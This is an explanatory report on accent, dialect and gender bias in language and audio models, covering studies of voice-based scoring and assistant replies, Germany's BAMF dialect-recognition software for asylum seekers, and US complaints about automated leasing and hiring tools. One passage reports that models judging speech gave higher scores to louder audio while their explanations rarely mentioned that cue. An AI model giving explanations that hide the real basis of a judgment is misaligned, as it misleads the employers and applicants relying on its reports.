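The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer based only on content and not on dialect. Ullasci and colleagues tested this, using a second language model to score the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The gap between dialects fell from 2.03 to 0.67 for Claude Haiku but rose from 1.19 to 1.47 for Llama. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its gap to 1.95. The gap was smallest for all three models tested when one copy of the model answered, another criticised the answer and a third revised it. That process would add delay to a live call. The model doing the scoring may also share the bias.

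Kondapally and colleagues retrained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the ratings it had given the tweet's translation. This narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others, but the paper gives conflicting lists of which. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. It measures how a model's internal states differ between the two dialects, then shifts those states while the model runs. This moved the model's choices about twice as far as the best alternative method did, but the choices were about how to continue a text, not about the person who wrote it.

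### From tweets to telephone calls

None of these experiments involved a real applicant or caller. Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, and they acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. A leasing agent usually has facts to work with, and a stereotype can have little effect if the agent only checks whether an income is three times the rent. It can have more effect when the agent decides whether a caller sounds serious, how much to tell them or whether to transfer them to a person. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested a task closer to these judgements. When six models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the label differed between the two dialects in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences are noise from the translations, but the rest could change how long a caller waits if an agent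 sends angry callers to a different queue.

Tweets also differ from transcripts in spelling. The tweet about bad dreams ends "cus they be feelin too real", and a recogniser would probably write *because* and *feeling*, which removes the spelling that suggests pronunciation but keeps *they be*. Grammar alone can be enough to trigger the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features separately, including this use of *be*, a missing *is* or *are*, *ain't* and a missing *-s* on verbs. Each triggered the stereotypes on its own, though some did so much more strongly than others.

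These features are also common in speech. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted them in the CORAAL interviews and in tweets. A missing *is* or *are* appeared in 355 of every 10,000 sentences in the interviews and 255 in the tweets. Multiple negation, as in *I don't never have no problems*, appeared in 515 and 250 respectively. Interview sentences are longer, and after adjusting for length, missing verbs are about a fifth less frequent in the interviews than in the tweets, and multiple negatives about a fifth more frequent. The counts are rough. The software that detected missing verbs was 96% accurate, but most sentences have no missing verb, so software that never detected one would be about as accurate.

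A real recogniser would also alter some of the grammar. Mojarad and Tang note that speakers leave out *is* and *are* only where mainstream speakers could shorten them, so a recogniser can easily write *he's a pastor* for *he a pastor*. That could protect the caller by hiding the dialect from the language model, but other errors could make the caller seem incoherent. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run recorded calls through a recogniser and have a language model judge the transcripts, which none of these studies did.

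## Audio models given the same words in different accents

Researchers test an audio language model for accent bias by keeping the words the same, changing the voice and comparing the responses, roughly as Baugh did with landlords. A cascade with a perfect recogniser would treat all the speakers alike, because their transcripts would be identical. If an audio model's output changes, something in the sound caused the change, but it is harder to show that the cause was the accent.

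### Models that score speakers

In a study reported in November 2026, Ahia, Tsvetkov and colleagues at the University of Washington had four audio models rate interview answers, presentations and English tests spoken in five accents on a scale of 1 to 7. American and British voices got the highest scores, and Chinese and Nigerian voices got the lowest.

The gap appeared in the scores for both content and delivery. A lower delivery score is sometimes defensible, since an English test may be meant to measure pronunciation, but a content score is supposed to depend on what the speaker said. Anita Henderson's listeners similarly judged people's intelligence from hearing them count to twenty.

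The models also transcribed the speech accurately, so mishearing is an unlikely cause. It is still possible, because a model might recognize words less accurately when scoring than when transcribing.

Even a small gap matters if an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 20% of applicants with American accents score above the cut-off. If equally good applicants with another accent score 0.3 points lower on average, only about 13% of them score above it.

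The gap was larger with recordings of 52 human speakers than with synthetic voices. Synthetic voices allow a more controlled comparison because a speech synthesiser can read the same script in every accent without changing the microphone or the room. Human recordings are closer to what an employer's system would receive, but the speakers differ in fluency, speed and equipment. With about ten speakers for each of the five accents, a few hesitant speakers could shift a group's average.

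Synthetic accents may be too mild. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) describes a survey in which people guessed the accents of stock voices from two speech services. For one of the services, ElevenLabs, the guesses matched the company's label 100% of the time for American voices and 82% for British ones, but only 12% for Indian and 10% for African. If a voice labeled African doesn't sound African to people, a test that uses it will probably understate how differently a model treats African speakers. Speech services may have improved since then, and the Washington voices may be better.

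Audio models may also react to properties of a recording that are unrelated to accent. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that six models that judge speech gave higher scores to louder audio. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue that had changed their scores. These models were judging how natural or how good the speech sounded, so the result may not carry over to interview answers. If it does, an interview scorer would favour applicants with better microphones, and its explanation of a low score wouldn't give the employer the real reason. For part of the study, the researchers set 800 recordings to the same loudness and trimmed the silence from each end before comparing them. Comparisons between groups of human speakers need the same controls.

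### Assistants that answer questions

Most voice agents don't score callers, so any unequal treatment takes the form of a vaguer or shorter answer for the disadvantaged caller. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, whose models couldn't name the accents they heard, measured this with 40 questions from eight everyday scenarios. They cloned twelve voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six accents, and had each voice ask every question twice, once with hesitations. Three audio models gave a total of 2,880 replies.

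Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, then rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It received only the text of the question and the reply, so the speaker's accent couldn't directly affect its ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between accents (p = 0.33).

Next, the judge compared pairs of replies to the same question, seeing each pair in both orders. If its two verdicts differed, the researchers recorded a tie. Replies to the Eastern European voices won 142 of their 450 comparisons (31.6%), lost 192 and tied 116. Their win rate was the lowest of any accent, but it looks worse than it is because the total includes ties. Without ties, they won 42.5%, where 50% would be even.

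The p-value of 0.007 that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues report for this result overstates the evidence. The 450 comparisons involve only 90 Eastern European replies, each compared with five others, so one poor reply could account for five losses. The test is also only for the accent that did worst of the six. The comparisons came from a subset of scenarios that included the one with the most bias in the first round of ratings.

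In a third test, the judge saw the replies to all six accents together and picked the best and the worst. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues converted these choices into a "worth" for each accent, with the six worths adding up to 1. The chance that a reply to accent *a* is the best in a set is then:

P(*a* is best) = worth of *a* ÷ sum of the worths in the set

If accent made no difference, each accent's worth would be about 0.167. The worths estimated from the judge's choices ranged from 0.151 to 0.184, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

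The replies weren't equally good, though, because people who read them could tell them apart. Eighteen participants did the same task with four replies at a time, also without knowing the speakers' accents. Their choices gave these worths:

| Accent | Worth |
|---|---|
| Indian English | 0.249 |
| Mainstream US English | 0.202 |
| Latin American | 0.157 |
| Southern British English | 0.152 |
| Chinese | 0.126 |
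| Eastern European | 0.114 |

The Chinese and Eastern European accents had significantly lower worths than the US accent. Under the formula, a reader choosing between replies to the US and Eastern European voices would prefer the reply to the US voice about 64% of the time. This is better evidence than the 31.6%, although only 18 people supplied the 420 rankings. The Chinese accent did badly both here and in the Washington study. But prestige alone doesn't explain the results, since Indian English came first and Southern British English fourth.

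The model judge rated 879 replies 1 or 2 for helpfulness. Most of these were vague rather than wrong, and they were about half as long as the replies rated 4 or 5. The woman with an Eastern European accent got low-rated replies in 100 of 240 cases (41.7%), compared with 60 of 240 (25%) for the woman with a Southern British accent. The difference is probably not due to chance, but each figure comes from one cloned voice, so the voice or the cloning may have caused it rather than the accent.

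All but four of the low-rated replies came from OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio. LFM2-Audio's problem may be partly due to speech recognition errors. Its word error rate was 57% for the Eastern European voices, which got its least helpful replies, and 15% for the Southern British voices, which got its most helpful ones. Those rates include cases where it answered instead of transcribing. The third model, Qwen3-Omni, had an error rate between 6% and 8% for every accent. Its average helpfulness still varied between accents, but only by 0.14 points, compared with 0.59 for LFM2-Audio.

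In a follow-up, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Klejch and colleagues (2026) measured the replies directly instead of using a model judge. They separated poor service, such as an off-topic or low-effort reply, from bias in a reply that makes sense. The share of low-quality replies ranged from 15% to 33% across combinations of accent and gender, but the sample was too small for the differences to be significant. They also proposed using voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like a different speaker, so that people can ask a question in several voices and compare the replies. Without it, a renter who suspects unequal treatment would find it hard to check, because each caller hears only the answer to their own voice.

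### Assumptions about the speaker

Cloned voices leave open whether the same effects occur with real ones. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, used recordings of people and let the models answer freely. They gave 12 audio models a recording and one of five tasks:

- suggest three hobbies for the speaker;
- write a short story about an imaginary person for the speaker;
- act as a casting director and decide what role the speaker could play;
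- act as a luxury shop assistant and guess the customer's budget and interests;
- act as a senior HR manager and assess the speaker as a job candidate.

A language model then extracted the attributes in each answer, such as occupation or budget. A human annotator agreed with 97% of a sample of 2,280 extracted attributes.

For each attribute, Lin and colleagues measured how much the distribution of answers differed between groups of speakers. With two groups, their score reduces to:

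score = 100 × ½ × Σ |share among women − share among men|

The sum covers every value of the attribute. Suppose a model suggests hiking to 60% of men and 40% of women, and cooking to everyone else. The two differences are 0.2 each, so the score is 20, meaning a fifth of the suggestions to one group would have to change to match the other's. With more than two groups, the score compares each group with the average of all of them. The score ranges from 0 for identical treatment to 100 for no overlap.

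The highest score was 46, for the hobbies that a model called DeSTA suggested to women and men. DeSTA suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. A score of 46 means that the two distributions overlap by 54%, although Lin and colleagues describe them as barely overlapping.

They tested gender with recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 sentences. They tested accent with two collections. In one, 406 people with six different first languages each read the same English paragraph. In the other, 24 people, also with six first languages, each read the same 400 sentences. The table gives the average score of the 12 models, with the number of models that showed a significant difference in brackets:

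| Task | Gender | Accent, 406 speakers | Accent, 24 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 14.0 (12) | 12.3 (6) | 8.3 (7) |
| Story | 12.1 (12) | 9.9 (6) | 6.0 (7) |
| Shop assistant | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (3) | 6.3 (8) |
| Casting | 6.1 (12) | 8.3 (3) | 4.6 (9) |
| Job candidate | 1.9 (5) | 2.3 (1) | 2.0 (7) |

All 12 models treated women's and men's voices differently on every task except the job assessment. The evidence for accent differences is weaker, although the average scores in the 406-speaker column are similar to the gender scores. Small groups produce positive scores by chance even if a model is fair, and with one recording per person, there are only about 68 recordings per accent. One model's hobby suggestions had an accent score of 16.4 that was not statistically significant, while another's had a score of 5.6 that was. The sizes of the scores therefore can't be compared across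 columns.

The reassuring job assessments may show little about real interviews, because the speakers read a set paragraph or a neutral sentence and the models had no interview answer to assess. For the 406 speakers, four models scored exactly zero across six groups, which almost certainly means that each model gave practically everyone the same assessment. For the 24 speakers, who each supplied far more recordings, seven of the 12 models assessed the accents slightly differently.

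A more basic reason these results don't contradict the Washington ones is that all the speakers in both accent collections learned English as a second language. Lin and colleagues could test whether a model treats Korean and Spanish accents differently, but not whether it treats both worse than an American accent. The Washington study found that American and British voices scored highest, and Lin and colleagues included no comparable voices.

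The score also shows only that two groups got different answers, not which group did worse. Some of the differences are harmless, such as the shop assistants sending men to menswear more often than women. The guesses about budget are more worrying. In one example, DeSTA labelled a male speaker a big spender and a female speaker a "Mid-Tier Practical Buyer", though both said the same thing. If a letting company's AI agent made such guesses, it could mention different flats to different callers, as the HUD studies found human agents already do.

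### Voices and names as cues to gender

Audio models may stereotype people more when given a recording of their voice than when given their name in text. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,370 recordings of everyday speech by real and synthetic female and male voices with British or American accents. Each recording had a counterpart with the same words and accent, spoken by someone of the other gender and a similar age. The models chose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as *lawyer* or *legal assistant*, or *logical* or *emotional*.

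Holtermann and colleagues measured the bias with a log odds ratio. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

log odds ratio = log (odds of the male-stereotyped term for men ÷ odds of the male-stereotyped term for women)

A score of zero means gender made no difference, and a positive score means the choices followed the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores, 0.63 for occupations and 0.34 for adjectives. A model that chose the male-stereotyped job for 58% of men and 42% of women would score 0.63. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

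Holtermann and colleagues also gave the models the same words in writing, with a typically male or female name in front. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for occupations fell to 0.23, equivalent to choosing the male-stereotyped job for 53% of men and 47% of women. On average across the models, the score was 0.11 higher for voice than for text for occupations and 0.14 higher for adjectives.

This comparison is between a voice and a name, so it doesn't show that speech is inherently worse than text. Developers may have reduced bias against names first, as Törnberg's results for written dialect suggest.

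Holtermann and colleagues' margins of error are too small. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro's occupation score between 0.59 and 0.67, a range calculated by treating all 49,320 answers per task as independent. But those answers come from 1,370 recordings, and recordings of the same person tend to get similar answers. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each speaker as the unit of analysis. A gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test, but some of the smaller ones might not.

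The models that were better at identifying a speaker's gender also stereotyped more. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified gender correctly 99% of the time, while Llama-Omni, which was right 36% of the time, showed no significant bias. Holtermann and colleagues note that common benchmarks for audio models reward identifying gender, so developers who aim for high scores may make this bias worse. The link is based on seven models, and the more capable ones might stereotype more for other reasons. The eighth, GPT-4o Audio, refused to identify gender because of a safeguard. It was also the exception to the finding that voice increased bias, but one model isn't enough to show that the safeguard was the reason.

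In another test, the models received recordings of a woman and a man saying the same thing and wrote a profile of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of using *analytical* were almost 11 times higher for men, and its odds of using *engaging* were 6 times higher for women. These ratios are much larger than those from the forced choices, although the two tests differ in too many ways to compare precisely. The larger ratios fit the finding of Kondapally and colleagues that language models treat dialects more unequally when given both side by side.

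Holtermann and colleagues also changed the pitch of the recordings, and the strength of the stereotypes changed with it. This is good evidence that pitch itself influences the models, so adjusting a recording's pitch before a model processes it might reduce the stereotyping. Accent would be harder to adjust, since even Baugh's versions of *hello* differed in several features at once.

In a survey of 1,000 people in the US, Holtermann and colleagues found that 43.6% would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. About 43% of people who had never used a chatbot were strongly concerned, compared with 8% of daily users. A renter who calls a building may never learn that its voice agent makes such inferences.

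### Benchmarks that found little effect

The strongest contrary evidence is *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), which tested nine audio models on 11,200 spoken multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, with 28 versions of each of 400 questions. The researchers varied the language, the speaker's accent and gender, and the order of the options to see how much the answers changed.

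One of their measures was entropy. If a model picks option *i* in a share *p* of the versions of a question, the entropy is:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy, summed over the answer options, is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if it picks all the options equally often. The researchers found the models "relatively robust to demographic factors", but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the options.

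These results suggest that a caller's accent will rarely change an agent's answers to factual questions. If a caller asks whether a building allows dogs, for example, the answer is in the landlord's records. But many of a voice agent's decisions have no single correct answer.

Entropy also doesn't measure who is affected. Changing the order of the options can alter a model's answers more than an accent does, but any caller can occasionally get an unfavorable order. A caller has the same accent on every call, so even a small effect can add up for that person.

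*AHELM* (2025) tested 14 audio models from three developers, plus three simple cascades for comparison, on ten aspects that included bias and fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on more aspects than any other model, but its transcription quality differed significantly between groups of speakers, which was not the case for most other models. The bias test uses synthetic recordings to check whether a model avoids stereotypes, so it shares the weakness of other tests that rely on synthetic voices.

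BBQ is a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes. Its questions describe people in words, so when they are spoken aloud, a model can show bias in response to the content, the speaker's voice or both. To tell these apart, a spoken version of BBQ varies the voice while keeping the content fixed. On this version, LLaMA-Omni amplified bias in response to the speaker's gender and accent, while Qwen2-Audio mostly disregarded both.

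### One model, opposite results

Three models look fair in one of these tests and biased in another:

| Model | Little or no bias | Clear bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Mostly disregarded gender and accent on spoken BBQ questions | Highest gender score of 12 models when writing stories, 38.0 (Lin and colleagues) |
| LLaMA-Omni | No significant gender stereotyping when choosing terms (Holtermann and colleagues) | Amplified gender and accent bias on spoken BBQ questions |
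| Voxtral | No significant gender stereotyping when choosing terms (Holtermann and colleagues) | Significant gender differences on all five open-ended tasks (Lin and colleagues) |

The Voxtral results may come from different versions of the model, but that explanation doesn't apply to the other two. Differences in the task probably explain most of the contradictions. The speaker's voice is of little use in answering a multiple-choice question with a correct answer, but it is almost the only information available when a model is asked to suggest hobbies for a stranger. Scoring an interview falls somewhere in between, because the score depends on the answer but also requires judgement.

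Tasks that force a choice can also create differences that wouldn't otherwise appear, because a model told to call a speaker either logical or emotional has to base the choice on something. Free answers avoid this but are harder to measure, because a model can word the same negative judgment in many ways that an automated count of attributes won't pick up.

Whether a study finds a difference between accents also depends on what it measures. If a model scores one accent 5.0 out of 7 and another 4.7 but describes both speakers as "competent", a study that averages scores will find a difference and one that counts descriptions will not. The near-zero differences in job assessments from Lin and colleagues and the gap found at the University of Washington can therefore both be right. In the replies that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues collected, the same model judge's comparisons of two replies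 showed a significant gap, but its rankings of six did not.

A study with only one cloned voice per accent and gender can't separate differences between individual voices from differences between groups. Using 406 speakers makes this possible, but with one short recording from each, the accent scores are so noisy that only large differences are detectable. The study with human readers and the Washington study both included native-sounding voices for comparison and found some foreign accents at a disadvantage. Studies that only compare foreign accents with each other can't rule out such a disadvantage.

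### Newer models

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies. Holtermann and colleagues tested models that were current in November 2025, including GPT-4o Audio and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and small open models. Scale Labs, which compares voice models head-to-head, ranks Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash highest among models that take speech and reply in text, and also tests GPT Realtime 1.5. Lin, Holtermann, Bokkahalli Satish and their colleagues did not test any of these newer systems on speech. Gemini 3 Flash appears in their work only as a judge of text.

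A few comparisons between older and newer models suggest that bias may decline. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio scored 38.0 for gender differences in stories, while the two versions of its successor, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 1.7 and 2.5. The successors also had the lowest average bias of all the models. The next generation, Qwen3-Omni, gave only four low-rated replies out of 960 in the experiment with cloned voices, which left less room for differences between groups.

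But the models that Holtermann and colleagues found most biased were generally the larger, more capable ones, and Qwen3-Omni identified speakers' gender almost perfectly. Better models may therefore close the gap in helpfulness while making more assumptions about the person speaking. Newer models also still mishear speech. Scale Labs reports that GPT Realtime 1.5 often replies in the wrong language because it misunderstands short, noisy prompts.

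## Germany's software for inferring asylum seekers' origin from speech

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) bought software that infers where a speaker comes from, and uses it on asylum seekers who can't document their origin. A wrong result can count against someone who faces deportation. In a voice agent, by contrast, inferring a speaker's origin is at most a side effect. Most of the public information about BAMF's software comes from the federal government's written answers to MPs from Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party.

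### Two minutes on the telephone

BAMF tried out the software in Bamberg from April to July 2017 and extended the trial to other sites that September, according to the federal government (Bundesregierung) in *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017). Nationwide use began in April 2018. BAMF calls the software DIAS, short for "dialect identification assistant" in German, and uses it to test people aged 14 or over who have no passport and haven't otherwise shown where they come from.

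*Where Are You Really From?* (2026), a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, describes the procedure. When someone files an asylum claim, a staff member dials an in-house number and hands them the phone. The applicant describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of several dialects and gives a probability for each, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

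The first version covered Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, and BAMF later added Maghrebi, the Arabic of north-west Africa. In July 2022 it added Persian and two languages of Afghanistan, Dari and Pashto. It stopped testing Pashto speakers in April 2023 to process the large number of Afghan cases faster. The MPs whose questions the Bundesregierung answers in *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026) found this odd, since the government had said that the tool made officers' work easier. BAMF was considering a Kurdish model in 2017 and still planning one in 2022, but Kurdish isn't among the languages that Verfassungsblog lists for 2026.

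The case officer receives the result before the asylum interview and is meant to use it to ask more specific questions. If it conflicts with the applicant's account, the officer raises this and the applicant can respond. The government repeated in its latest answer, from November 20, 2026, that the results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's stated origin. However, officers record whether each report "supports" the applicant. In 2018, the government was asked how often an unfavourable report had led to a rejection and had no information.

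The office ran 9,923 tests in 2020, 29,632 in 2022 and 22,947 in the first half of 2023, according to the Bundesregierung's November 2023 answer, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.

### The recognition rate

The government's first answer gave an error rate of about 20%. Later answers avoid that term and give a "recognition rate", the share of test recordings whose dialect the software identifies correctly:

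| Date of statement | Arabic dialects | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | about 80% | |
| December 2018 | about 85%, Levantine over 90% | |
| August 2022 | about 80% from 2017 to 2020, then about 85% | Dari and Persian 73%, Pashto 78% |
| November 2023 | about 87% | |
| June 2026 | up to 85% | |

The Bundesregierung's statements from 2018 and 2022 contradict each other. Its *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) put the rate at 85%, but its *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022) says the rate stayed around 80% until the office first retrained the models in 2021.

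According to the 2018 answer, BAMF tested the software on several hundred Arabic recordings that language experts had validated and that had not been used to build the models. Testing on unseen recordings is good practice, but the sample was small. With 300 recordings, for example, the margin of error on a rate of 85% would be about 4 points, so the difference between 85% and 87% could be due to chance. Recordings that experts can label with confidence are also probably easier to classify than those of applicants who mix dialects.

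Performance probably varies between dialects too, because the office had far more recordings of some than of others. In 2022 it had 6,680 training recordings for Levantine Arabic, 1,158 for Iraqi and 614 for Dari. Most came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a speech and text archive at the University of Pennsylvania. BAMF last checked the quality of its training data in 2023, according to Verfassungsblog, and has bought no new data since.

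Outside researchers have published no evaluation of the software. The government planned a scientific study for 2018 but said that year that the study hadn't started. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, and the results were still unpublished as of June 2026.

### How many flagged applicants told the truth

An accuracy of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the people whose stories the software contradicts are lying. That share also depends on how many of the people tested give a false origin, which the government hasn't published. Call an applicant "flagged" if the report doesn't support their account. Then:

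share of flagged applicants who told the truth = (1 − f) × e ÷ [(1 − f) × e + f × d]

Here f is the share of applicants who give a false origin, e is the chance that the software flags a true account and d is the chance that it flags a false one. The table assumes that the 87% applies both ways, so that e is 13% and d is 87%. The shares of false claims are also assumptions. The counts are for 10,000 applicants:

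| Assumed share of false claims | False accounts flagged | True accounts flagged | Flagged applicants who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 435 | 1,235 | 74% |
| 10% | 870 | 1,170 | 57% |
| 20% | 1,740 | 1,040 | 37% |
| 30% | 2,610 | 910 | 26% |

If fewer than 13% of applicants give a false origin, most of those flagged are telling the truth.

Government figures on how many applicants are flagged narrow the range. In the first half of 2023, 19% of reports did not support the applicant's stated origin. Under the same assumptions about accuracy, that share implies that about 8% of applicants gave a false origin and that 63% of those flagged told the truth. If the same rates held for all 22,947 tests, about 2,700 of the 4,400 people flagged would have been truthful.

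This estimate is sensitive to e, and there is evidence that e isn't 13% for everyone. In the first half of 2022, the reports failed to support the stated origin of only 3% of Moroccans and 4% of Algerians. If the software misjudged 13% of true accounts, both figures would be much higher, even if nobody lied. The software may be unusually good at Maghrebi Arabic, or officers may count borderline results as support. Practice seems to vary between offices. By November 2018, the Heidelberg centre had recorded 2 unsupportive reports out of 354, while Eisenhüttenstadt had recorded 61 out of 112.

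If e is 5% on average, the reported 19% implies that about 17% of applicants gave a false origin and that 22% of those flagged told the truth. Depending on the assumption, between a fifth and two-thirds of flagged applicants may have been truthful. The office could narrow this range by following up a random sample of flagged applicants.

For some nationalities, a flag may mean very little. In the first half of 2022, 70.6% of reports on Sudanese applicants and 72.2% of those on Yemenis didn't support their accounts. The software has no model of Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, so many truthful applicants might not match any of its dialects well. False claims could also explain the figures, and the flags alone can't show which explanation is right. The Yemeni share was only 8.7% in 2021, but the jump may reflect small numbers, since the percentages would fit 2 of 23 reports in 2021 and 13 of 18 in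 the first half of 2022. Eisenhüttenstadt, which had a high share of flags, had also tested about a third of all Sudanese applicants by November 2018.

The formula also treats all false accounts as equally easy to detect, which they aren't. For example, Jordanians and Syrians both speak Levantine Arabic, so the software would probably support a Jordanian's claim to be Syrian.

### The office's case for the tool

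The government mainly argues that an applicant's dialect is often the only evidence of their origin besides their own account. It also argued in 2018 that the tool had spared the office many expert reports, which cost much more. The software cost about €831,000 in 2021, or roughly €55 per test. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, the government has also claimed benefits such as faster procedures and less fraud.

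At the 2017 launch, an official said that with the software "we would not have had Franco A.", according to DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology*. Franco A. was a German army officer who had posed as a Syrian refugee while speaking French. The case is a poor example of the software's usefulness, because people could tell he was speaking French without it.

A better argument for the tool is that it can help people who have no documents. If 10% of accounts are false and the 87% accuracy rate holds for both true and false accounts, about 98% of applicants whose accounts the software supports are telling the truth, up from 90% before the test. A false flag should lead only to a few extra questions. Many screening tests produce more false alarms than this and are still useful because a more reliable check follows.

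This defence depends on officers treating a flag as a reason to ask questions, and an article on Verfassungsblog casts doubt on whether they always do. BAMF doesn't specifically train its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and couldn't say exactly how officers weigh the report in their decisions. When the office introduced the software, the staff who operate it received a total of about four hours of training on it and three other tools.

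Operators can also make mistakes. MPs obtained one report based on 25.7 seconds of speech, although the office's instructions require at least two minutes. The government replied that it didn't know of any breaches of the instructions, but acknowledged in its *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) that too little speech was a known source of error.

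### Dialects and borders

Even a perfect recogniser would identify a speaker's dialect rather than their country of origin. Dialect boundaries often don't follow national borders, and people in border regions may not speak a single distinct dialect. In eastern Syria, for example, many people speak Arabic that resembles Iraqi varieties. Syrians made up about half of the people tested in 2021 and 2022, and the reports didn't support the stated origin of around 30% of them, but the published figures don't give separate results for people from eastern Syria.

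The linguist Mark Liberman, who has long directed the Linguistic Data Consortium, thought the attempt to distinguish the newer languages, Persian, Dari and Pashto, was "probably pretty much hopeless", according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*. The recognition rates of 73% and 78% suggest that the software can distinguish them to some extent, but they are well below the rate for Arabic.

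Speech also changes over a lifetime, especially for people who grow up in exile or spend years on the move. For *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, Mrkaja (2025) interviewed a Syrian social worker who had spent five years in another country before he reached Germany in 2019. A child who left Syria at four and went to school in Egypt might sound Egyptian and still be Syrian.

In 2018, the government responded that the software focuses on phonetics, so the language skills a person acquires are irrelevant. But people acquire pronunciation too, as Baugh's three voices show. In *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), BAMF itself refused to release its data protection assessment of the software, partly because applicants might practise phonetic and syntactic features to suit a favourable country of origin. If people can learn those features through practice, a child in exile can also pick them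 up unintentionally.

These objections apply most to the people the office tests. Verfassungsblog points out that the office would not need the software if an applicant's dialect were clear from the start. Someone with a mixed dialect is therefore more likely to get a misleading report, and the procedure has no step for identifying such people beforehand.

Germany was the only country using software like this as of June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. Several other countries, including Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, have taken part in a pilot project on sharing language analysis, and BAMF has demonstrated its tool in Norway and Switzerland.

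### Expert analysis and the courts

BAMF has commissioned linguists to assess applicants' origins since 1998. They work from a recorded interview of about 30 minutes, and the office gives their reports more weight than the software's. The experts confirmed the stated country in 324 of 702 reports from 2016 (46%) and in 256 of 454 from 2017 (56%). The software's confirmation rate is about 78%, but the office consults the experts only in doubtful cases, so the difference doesn't show that they are stricter.

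An expert can consider where a person has lived and say that the evidence is inconclusive. But the office doesn't automatically commission an expert report when the software flags someone. It does so only in exceptional cases, if serious doubts remain after the interview, and no linguist rechecks the software's results. As of 2017 the government hadn't compared the two methods on the same applicants, and in 2023 it wasn't counting how many people tested by the software went on to an expert. Comparing the methods on a random sample of applicants would be the most direct check of the software's accuracy in real cases.

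Courts have said more about human language analysts than about the software. In *MN and KY* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered a Swedish company's language reports on two people who said they came from Somalia. It accepted that such reports can be evidence, even if the analysts remain anonymous, but held that judges must decide in each case how much weight to give them. It also criticised the analysts for commenting on the applicants' knowledge of their home area without showing they were qualified to do so.

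The German software has had no comparable scrutiny. The government knew of no court cases about it in 2017 or 2018, and Verfassungsblog found none pending in June 2026. Apart from any challenge under EU rules on sorting people by biometric data, applicants can dispute a result in the interview and offer other evidence, but they can't find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result influenced the decision.

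## Complaints against automated leasing and hiring systems

In the United States, renters, employees and job applicants have challenged automated systems in court and before government agencies. Three of these disputes are relevant to voice agents, though none concerns an agent that treated a caller worse because of an accent. A housing group near Chicago sued over a leasing chatbot that turned away renters with housing vouchers, a Deaf Indigenous woman complained about a recorded job interview, and a job applicant is suing the recruitment-software company Workday over more than 100 rejections. Only the interview involved speech. The chatbot worked in text and Workday's software screens written applications, so those two cases are relevant only by analogy.

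### A chatbot that refused vouchers

Elizabeth Richardson, who is Black, tried to rent an apartment in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb, using a Housing Choice Voucher. Under this federal programme, the tenant pays about 30% of household income in rent and the local housing authority pays the rest. According to Open Communities (2024), the non-profit fair-housing group she complained to, an AI leasing agent on the website of the management company, Harbor Group, told her the company wouldn't accept her voucher.

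PERQ, a company in Indianapolis, supplied the chatbot. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes a bot that posed as a leasing assistant, detected renters with vouchers and sent them a preprogrammed refusal. According to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024), it announced a "no Housing Choice Voucher/No Section 8 Policy". (Section 8 is an older name for the programme.)

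Open Communities began investigating 99 of the properties in February 2023. Its investigators collected the chatbot's replies in several states and found more than 100 automated refusals, according to WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*. This evidence is unusually clear because the replies were preprogrammed. HUD's researchers had to estimate how often chance explained a difference between two testers, but chance plays almost no role when a bot gives every voucher holder the same answer.

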